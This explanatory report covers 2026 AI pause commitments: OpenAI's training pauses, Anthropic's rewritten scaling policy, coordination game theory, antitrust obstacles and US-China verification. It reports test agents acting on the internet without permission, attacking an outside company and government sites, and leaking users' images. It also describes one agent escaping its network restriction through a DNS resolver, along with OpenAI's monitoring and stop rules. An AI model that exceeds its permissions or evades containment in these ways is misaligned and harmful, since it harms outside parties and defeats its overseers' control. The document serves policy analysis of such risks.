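OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents being tested had acted on the internet without permission. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that some of the attacks affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that agents had leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

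### How long OpenAI stopped

Accounts of "the pause" tend to merge several stops, which had different causes and lengths.

| What stopped | When it stopped | What prompted it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Late July 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be dangerous | 28 August |
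| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | 7 August | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | Piece by piece; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Training of the most capable models | After 20 September | Another agent reached the internet | By 24 October |

OpenAI continued some research even during the two-week stop. It first stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, and then reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that work on products continued throughout, and described the stop as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

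OpenAI says the new security measures came at "great cost" and delayed its research. Outside experts consulted by Forlini estimated that the company used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the attack. This estimate excludes the delay, which was probably the larger loss for a company racing its rivals.

One of the new measures is a small rule for stopping. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If an alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because this rule responds to what a model does, it leaves less room for argument than a capability threshold, which depends on what the model might be able to do.

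The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found, while working on an information-search task, that it could use a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it was again pausing training of its most advanced models.

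This time OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having testers attack the system again. These conditions were clearer than the one it gave for restarting the large run in August. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 24 October that training had resumed, about a month after the announcement.

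### Did a published threshold stop any training?

OpenAI's explanations of the first pause differ. In August it attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence about Astra, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause. The dates support Altman's account, because the two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI concluded in the first week of August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

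OpenAI's framework required the July pause only if a model involved in the break-in was Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it said Astra was the first model it had rated Critical.

Some outsiders thought the July models had already qualified for the Critical rating. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued this in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading supported this view, but he saw a possible defence. One route to the rating requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents might not have used the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

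A second criterion, which does not mention severity, weakens this defence. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The agents had chosen and attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. It is still debatable whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard.

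In Astra's case, the threshold prompted the partial halt of 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as a requirement of the framework and suggested it might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

It is less certain whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The duty to "halt further development" ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework does not make clear whether the stricter controls of 7 August qualified. If they did, OpenAI met its promise on the day it announced them. If they were only a first step, it should have stopped the rest of the work on Astra too.

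No company is known to have stopped all training of a model because the model crossed a published threshold. OpenAI's partial halt on Astra is the closest case. The company's two broader pauses, in July and September, began only after agents had escaped onto the internet.

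## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which it had never had to act on. It had concluded that it could not build the next set of required safeguards alone, and that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. It still promises to delay some dangerous models, but only under conditions that depend on what its rivals do.

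### The 2023 promise

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

Anthropic's promise set out a strict procedure. The company would regularly run tests designed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. If the model was close to the danger level, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a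 pause.

Anthropic's promise made almost no allowance for what rivals did. The company wrote that it was not acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk". It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its limits only after consulting governments.

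Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government. The main promise remained. In version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

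### What replaced it

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for itself can be much weaker than its recommendations for the industry. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic plans to apply its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require security that could keep out hackers working for a state. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic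 had previously presented this level of security as its own commitment.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not consider "hard commitments". One goal was to become better, by January 2027, at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Another goal was only to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic reported in April that it had done so, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

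The other new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. In each, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its released models and some internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models already pose a high risk, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to the danger that its models might act on harmful goals of their own. These pages also list ways the analysis could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

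Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticisms.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
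|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals' models are dangerous | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines each level before training models that need the level below | Recommendations for the industry and public goals for Anthropic |
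| Information for the public | Test results, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them after consulting the Trust | The board approves them in consultation with the Trust |

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix contains the two remaining promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

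The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may go ahead without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

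Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also don't cover a model that could help make biological weapons but could not greatly speed up research. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost, but that effort need not involve a delay. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to provide even the safeguards it has promised unconditionally.

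The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. Anthropic admits that it will often lack information about its rivals and will have to use its "best judgment" about whether either promise applies.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. In version 3.1, the company reworded the threshold for automated research and made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders little extra assurance.

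Version 3.2 was more useful because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, so management no longer has sole control over either decision.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. Now it must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds, which looks like a higher bar. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports, but also reduces the number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted copy, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200.

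### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while its competitors continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

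Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements at the higher safety levels by itself. Its announcement cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no realistic way to have such protections ready in time. The company would have had to pause, perhaps for years, or tighten security so much that the effect was similar.

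Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be inconclusive. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

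Finally, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, which the company counts as a success for its policy. But the U.S. federal government had prioritized economic growth and competition, and federal safety proposals had made little progress.

The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker than the one about unattainable safeguards. The old policy worked even when tests were ambiguous, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. The ambiguity made it harder for Anthropic to persuade others, but not to protect its own models. The argument about unattainable safeguards applies mainly to defence against states. Anthropic could have retained an unconditional promise to stop if it lacked the safeguards that it can provide alone.

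### The dispute over the change

Many people had understood the old policy as binding, and Anthropic had encouraged them to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of its policy for the British government, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic said it would not release a model that showed certain dangerous abilities, or train more powerful ones, until safeguards were in place. Critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that some people had made career decisions on that basis.

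Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of such decisions. He said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment does discuss them. But he wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

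The critics were right that Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly promised a pause, though Karnofsky describes what the company gave up as "implied unilateral commitments". The policy's list of initial commitments includes the words "We commit to pause training", which applied if a model was about to need stronger security than it had.

Critics also objected that a promise gives little assurance if the company can rewrite it when it becomes a burden. Anthropic had always reserved the right to make changes, but in 2023 it said it expected most updates to be "incremental". Karnofsky said he had always expected bigger changes, because first attempts at something new are usually poor. He considered this change urgent because safety teams needed to know whether to work on achievable improvements or on an ideal they could not reach. His reasons may justify the revision, but they also confirm the critics'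 point that outsiders could not rely on the earlier promise.

The new policy still requires a good deal of trust in Anthropic, which sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund write that it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Karnofsky accepted that the text does little to ensure that the reports are good, but hoped that Anthropic's first examples would set a standard for others. He also expected the reports to be more honest now that admitting a danger no longer triggers a shutdown.

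Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He thought such a pause might be right in other circumstances, but did not think he could define them reliably in advance.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to like it more. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking the old promise by releasing such a model would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They do not expect a report disclosing an unacceptable risk to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will drop their own promises without adopting the new reports.

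On the other hand, they value the information about internal models and the more concrete safety goals. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. But they think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that if companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies respond.

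### How rivals' conduct changes the promises

Other companies' frameworks also take account of rivals. In its original 2023 proposal, METR suggested that a company could continue development if less careful developers were rushing ahead, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Like Anthropic before 2026, OpenAI starts from full safeguards and may relax them because of what a rival does. Google DeepMind takes rivals' models into account when it judges risk. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too.

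The default matters most when a company does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its strict rule unless it has grounds to relax it. Anthropic may continue unless it has clear or strong evidence that one of its promises to delay applies. Either approach could also weaken standards across the industry if each company cites another's poor safeguards to justify its own. In 2023, Anthropic gave this danger of a "race to the bottom" as its reason for refusing to use rivals' models as an excuse.

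The promises to delay may soon be tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The same threshold now defines the "highly capable" models in the appendix, so whether Anthropic has to delay such a model could depend on what its rivals are about to build.

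Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

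## Can rival labs and countries slow down together?

Rival labs can slow down together if each can check that the others have slowed, and if a lab would lose more than it gained by cheating. But an agreement to slow down may break antitrust law, and the United States and China have no reliable way to check each other's training.

### Why each lab races

Suppose two labs, A and B, are building similar models, and each must decide whether to stop or keep racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab.

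| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

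Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing its promise to pause follows the same logic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

A penalty can make stopping the better choice. If a regulator catches a racing lab with probability p and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs, the expected penalty for racing is pF. If B stops, A expects 5 − pF from racing and 3 from stopping, so A stops when pF is greater than 2. If B races, A expects 1 − pF from racing and 0 from stopping, so A stops when pF is greater than 1. Once pF exceeds 2, each lab does better by stopping whatever the other does. A regulator that catches one offender in four would therefore need a penalty greater than 8. If pF is between 1 and 2, a lab will stop if its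 rival races but race if its rival stops, so one will probably race alone.

Labs can also try to coordinate without a regulator through conditional pledges, in which a lab promises to stop as long as its rival does. If B makes this pledge and can see everything A does, A can't race alone, because B would start again at once. A must choose between both stopping (3) and both racing (1), so it stops. If B can't see what A is doing, A can announce a stop, race in secret and get 5.

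Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose B has a probability q of catching A before A gains anything by cheating. Racing in secret is then worth 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q to A. This is less than 3 only if B has a better than even chance of catching A early (q > 1/2). The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay a model.

### Where the example misleads

The payoffs assume that a lab would rather win the race than stop together with its rival, but a lab that feared disaster enough would not. If it expected its own racing to cause harm that it counted as a loss of more than 2, that expected loss would work like the penalty, and the lab would stop even if its rival kept racing. A lab that thought the race would almost certainly end in catastrophe would see no value in winning.

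But fear has this effect only if the lab believes stopping would make it safer. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk points out that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

Stopping is also an all-or-nothing choice in the example, whereas real labs can pause briefly. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, presumably because a few weeks' delay does much less harm to a lab than losing the race. Real labs also face the choice repeatedly, so they can respond to cheating by resuming their own work. The threat of resuming is a weaker deterrent if a short lead could be decisive, as it might be if AI systems were building their own successors.

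Finally, the table leaves out everyone except the two labs. The public would bear much of the harm from a race, and customers might get worse products if the labs agreed to slow down.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for a joint stop dates from September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that when one lab finds a dangerous ability in a model, all the participating labs should stop work on similar models. Their plan has five steps:

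1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and take the same measures with their own similar models.
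4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The plan therefore also requires developers not to publish the weights of frontier models.

If the leading labs had joined such a scheme, OpenAI's warning in August 2026 about Astra's hacking ability could have stopped work on similar models at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar" or say where to set the thresholds, and competing companies would probably argue about both.

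They describe four versions of the scheme, from public pressure to a legal requirement.

| Version | Who tests the models | What makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
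| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor, under its contracts | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because a single developer that refuses to take part could cause severe harm. A pausing agreement would be legally binding, but a company could still break it and pay the penalty, as it would in the two-lab example if F were too small. Alternatively, an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could require its members to pause.

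Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between desirable and achievable. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, with less bias than a company testing its own models. The companies might not trust a single auditor with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. But if each had its own auditor, a company that was behind might want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

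They want the law to eventually require testing and pausing. This would probably secure the most compliance, and it is the only version that gives a democratic government a say in the decision. They warn that such a law would take time to pass and that companies would lobby to weaken it.

All four versions could go wrong in other ways. The leading company might raise a false alarm to hold back its competitors, although whistleblowers would make this risky. If the pause restricted only large training runs, developers might keep improving their algorithms, and their models could become much more capable as soon as those runs resumed. Alaga and Schuett concede that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, because it is new.

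### Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause

Anthropic's endorsement of an option to pause came from its research institute in June 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out the conditions for a credible joint pause:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, must agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each lab must be able to verify that the others have stopped, and no one should be able to use the pause to get ahead in secret.
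- The agreement must specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

They wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the means of verification existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. This is close to a conditional pledge, but it is weaker because it states an expectation rather than a promise.

The timing drew suspicion. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers wondered whether the company was trying to stir up interest. A paper from Fudan University in China, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also pointed to the timing. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies.

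A commercial motive would not make the conditions wrong, and the two-lab example supports the emphasis on verification. But the statement requires very little of Anthropic until someone builds a way to verify a pause. The institute promised to work towards one through research and discussions, and its progress will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the statement.

### The antitrust problem

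Antitrust law might prevent even labs that trusted one another from agreeing on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the "rule of reason". But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell new products.

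The legal risk depends on how companies coordinate a pause. Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because companies that decide separately have made no agreement. A pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

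A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses to find out. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

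On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots filed the first lawsuit over such cooperation, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

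The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that it is "not in itself unlawful" for competitors to keep prices high by watching one another. Public support for an essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, which future plaintiffs would have if companies made a formal agreement to pause.

### Exemptions and guidance

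Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, asking the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller gives Altman some support on joint safety work, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the labs more room than the debate suggests. But a waiver for conversations would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down, which carries the greatest legal risk.

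In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on an attempt to obtain an exemption through Congress. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" refers to companies protecting themselves from competition.

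Other officials and commentators were just as hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

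For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. For example, a company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the arrangement. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

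The government has little general guidance on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the previous guidelines at the end of its term. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether they should issue new ones. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

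Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation to an antitrust exemption, arguing that the major developers lack the incentives to keep the public safe. The antitrust problem is therefore a stronger argument for a legal requirement than for letting companies agree on the pace among themselves.

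### The lead over China

An American law would not stop Chinese labs. If they kept their current pace, each month of an American pause would shorten the American lead by a month, and a long enough pause would put China ahead. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear this outcome. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists the White House's wish to keep an edge over China among the pressures against slowing down.

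The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of stronger American ones (known as distillation) and can steal American algorithms and models. If American labs slow down, they produce less for others to copy. If Chinese labs would move at half their usual speed without new American work, a four-month American pause would shrink the American lead by two months instead of four.

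The one-half figure is invented, and an American pause might slow Chinese labs by less than that at first, because they could keep copying the best existing American models until they caught up. Copying helps a follower catch up but is much less help in overtaking. If American labs prevented all copying through better security, they would protect their lead, but pausing would no longer slow China.

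Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that the worry about China was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to limit China's supply of advanced chips. They also believed that fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave Chinese companies less reason to build frontier language models. That last reason looks weaker now that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the leading developers.

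These replies make a reasonable case for a short slowdown at home, but not for an indefinite one. Lifland and colleagues themselves recommend moving to an international arrangement as early as possible.

### Verification between countries

Within one country, a regulator can impose the penalty F from the two-lab example, but no regulator has that power over both the United States and China. A joint slowdown would therefore depend largely on conditional pledges, which in turn depend on each country being able to see what the other is doing.

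Favaro and Clark think cheating would be much harder to detect, or rule out, under an AI agreement than under a weapons treaty. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many other purposes. A country that secretly kept training while others paused could also take the lead. As evidence that verification is possible, Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark do not think the world has that long.

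The two countries would first need a rule that inspectors could check. A ban on making models more capable would be hard to enforce, because developers can improve a model in many ways. Lifland and colleagues suggest rules on how companies use their computing power. For instance, a company might have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check these percentages. Lifland and colleagues designed the rules for the United States but think they could also work internationally with some changes.

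Inspectors would also need to know where all the large computing centres were, since even a perfect audit of the declared ones would not uncover a hidden one. They would need to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the company supplying the computing power could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the model's weights. The countries would also have to agree on who judges an alleged violation. They would have to detect violations early enough to respond before the cheater had gained much, and they would have less time to do this if AI research moved faster.

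The United States and China could begin talks before they have a way to verify a slowdown. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development at their September AI dialogue. It proposed that they set up a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. This might build some trust, but it would not let either country check the other's training.

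## What do the promises to slow down commit companies to?

The promises to slow down commit companies to very little. Only Anthropic has promised a delay of a definite length, which is to wait 14 days after training each major new model before using it to help build the next. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) say they agree with slowing down, but haven't said by how much or when. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it deals with audits and oversight, not speed.

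| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it committed anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down | Nothing |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei proposed a plan in three steps | Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| 12 September | Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei in public | Nothing |
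| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| 30 November | Amodei announced a waiting period and disclosed a delay in training | Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each major new model |

### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement about automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

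The employees asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools to use it did not yet exist. The signatories included Amodei and the top scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but no company took on any obligation.

Senior people at AI companies could start some of the work without a government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the obstacle is that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

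### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published on 12 September. Two developments had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it.

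Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

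His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

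Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The rest depends on rivals and governments, and Amodei also limited how far the slowdown should go. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China.

In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help contain an accident, but it is not a means of verification.

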